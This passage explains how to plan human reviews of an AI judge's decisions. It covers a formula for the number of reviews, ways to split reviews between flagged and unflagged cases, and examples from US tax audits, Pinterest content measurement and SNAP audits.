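Kim gives a formula for the number of human reviews. A team first decides how precise the answer must be, expressed as the number $n^*$ of human ratings that would be enough without any AI. It also needs $R^2$, the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's scores can predict. If every case has the same chance $\pi$ of review, then

$$\frac{1}{n^*} = \frac{1}{N}\left[1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,(1-R^2)\right]$$

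For a target of 200 ratings and an $R^2$ of 0.7, people need to review about 92 cases if the AI scores 400, and 65 if it scores 2,000. More AI scoring can't reduce the number of human reviews below $n^*(1-R^2)$, which is 60 here. If the AI's scores have no predictive value, people have to review all 200.

The value of $R^2$ has to come from an earlier set of human ratings. If that set overstates how well the judge predicts human ratings, the team will plan too few reviews, so Kim suggests using a low estimate to be safe. Kim also assumes that the human ratings are correct, which is doubtful for contested cases.

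A second AI is a poor substitute for human reviewers. A team can correct the second model's counts if it knows how often that model accepts right and wrong answers, but measuring those rates requires human labels. Choi and colleagues tested this approach on multiple-choice questions with 56 pairings of a model and an AI checker. Even in ideal conditions, only 6 pairings needed fewer human labels than having people review a random sample of answers, and none did on a harder test that included images.

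### Dividing a fixed number of reviews

A team corrects the most errors by reviewing flagged cases. In the worked example, 20% of reviews of flagged cases find an error, compared with 3% of reviews of unflagged cases. The table is for a team that can do 2,000 reviews and picks cases at random within each group.

| Flagged cases reviewed | Unflagged cases reviewed | Errors corrected, on average | 95% margin on the 240 unflagged errors |
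|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 400 | unknown |
| 1,900 | 100 | 383 | ±266 |
| 1,600 | 400 | 332 | ±130 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 230 | ±79 |

The first 100 random reviews mean giving up 17 corrections. A sample that small can't show whether the unflagged cases contain 240 errors or 100, but it would reveal a serious failure. If the judge were wrong on 15% of unflagged cases, reviewers would find about 15 errors instead of 3. Going from 400 to 1,000 random reviews means giving up another 102 corrections for a modest gain in precision, which few teams would find worthwhile. Samples of any of these sizes can still miss rare disasters.

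If measurement were the only goal, most reviews would go to the cases the judge is confident about, because there are so many of them. The standard rule gives each group reviews in proportion to its size multiplied by how much its errors vary. Here, unflagged cases would get about 1,260 of the 2,000 reviews. Giving large groups too few reviews makes the estimate less accurate. Choi and colleagues used 200 labels to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Their estimate was typically off by 4.6 percentage points when every confidence level got the same number of labels, and by 2.5 points when each level got labels in proportion to its size.

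It makes sense to review fewer cases where the judge predicts people's ratings well, but still some. Kim's example has two groups of 500 cases, with an $R^2$ of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The plan that reaches a target of 200 ratings with the fewest human reviews takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Reviewing both groups at the same rate would take about 101 in total, so the plan saves only about seven reviews.

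US tax audits show the same trade-off. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used past audits of tax returns from 2006 to 2014 to test different ways of choosing 600 returns a year. They compared how much unpaid tax each method found with how well it estimated average underpayment among all taxpayers.

| How the method chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Average bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate |
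|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Random, with better odds for risky returns | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Choosing only the riskiest returns found over three times as much money as choosing at random, but it gave a biased picture of everyone else. The estimates also varied little, which made the problem worse because they clustered around a wrong answer. The mixed method found almost as much money and removed nearly all the bias, but its estimates varied more from one run to the next. Random audits also burden honest people. Just over half of random audits found less than $200 owing, compared with 37% of the most targeted audits.

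The mixed method can use one queue for flagged and random cases. Every case has some chance of review, riskier cases have a higher chance, and the estimate is weighted to correct for the difference. The image-sharing platform Pinterest has measured rule-breaking content this way every day for over a year, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). A small constant in its formula ensures that even the safest-looking post can be sampled. But a language model labels the sampled posts, and people check only some of its labels.

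A very small chance of review can make the estimate unstable. If a case the AI was confident about had a one-in-a-thousand chance of review and the reviewer finds it was wrong, it counts as a thousand errors. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, warn that choosing cases by a model's uncertainty can therefore give worse estimates than random choice when the uncertainty scores are wrong. Their method makes the chances of review more equal when the scores are less reliable.

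States that adopt AI flags for SNAP could do much of this checking at little cost, because they already pay for a random audit. They would only need to record whether the AI had flagged each audited case. The audits would then show how many of the remaining errors were in cases the AI did not flag, and which kinds of error it kept missing. Because the audits averaged fewer than 900 cases per state in 2023, the numbers would be small, and a state might have to pool several years of audits or add its own random reviews.
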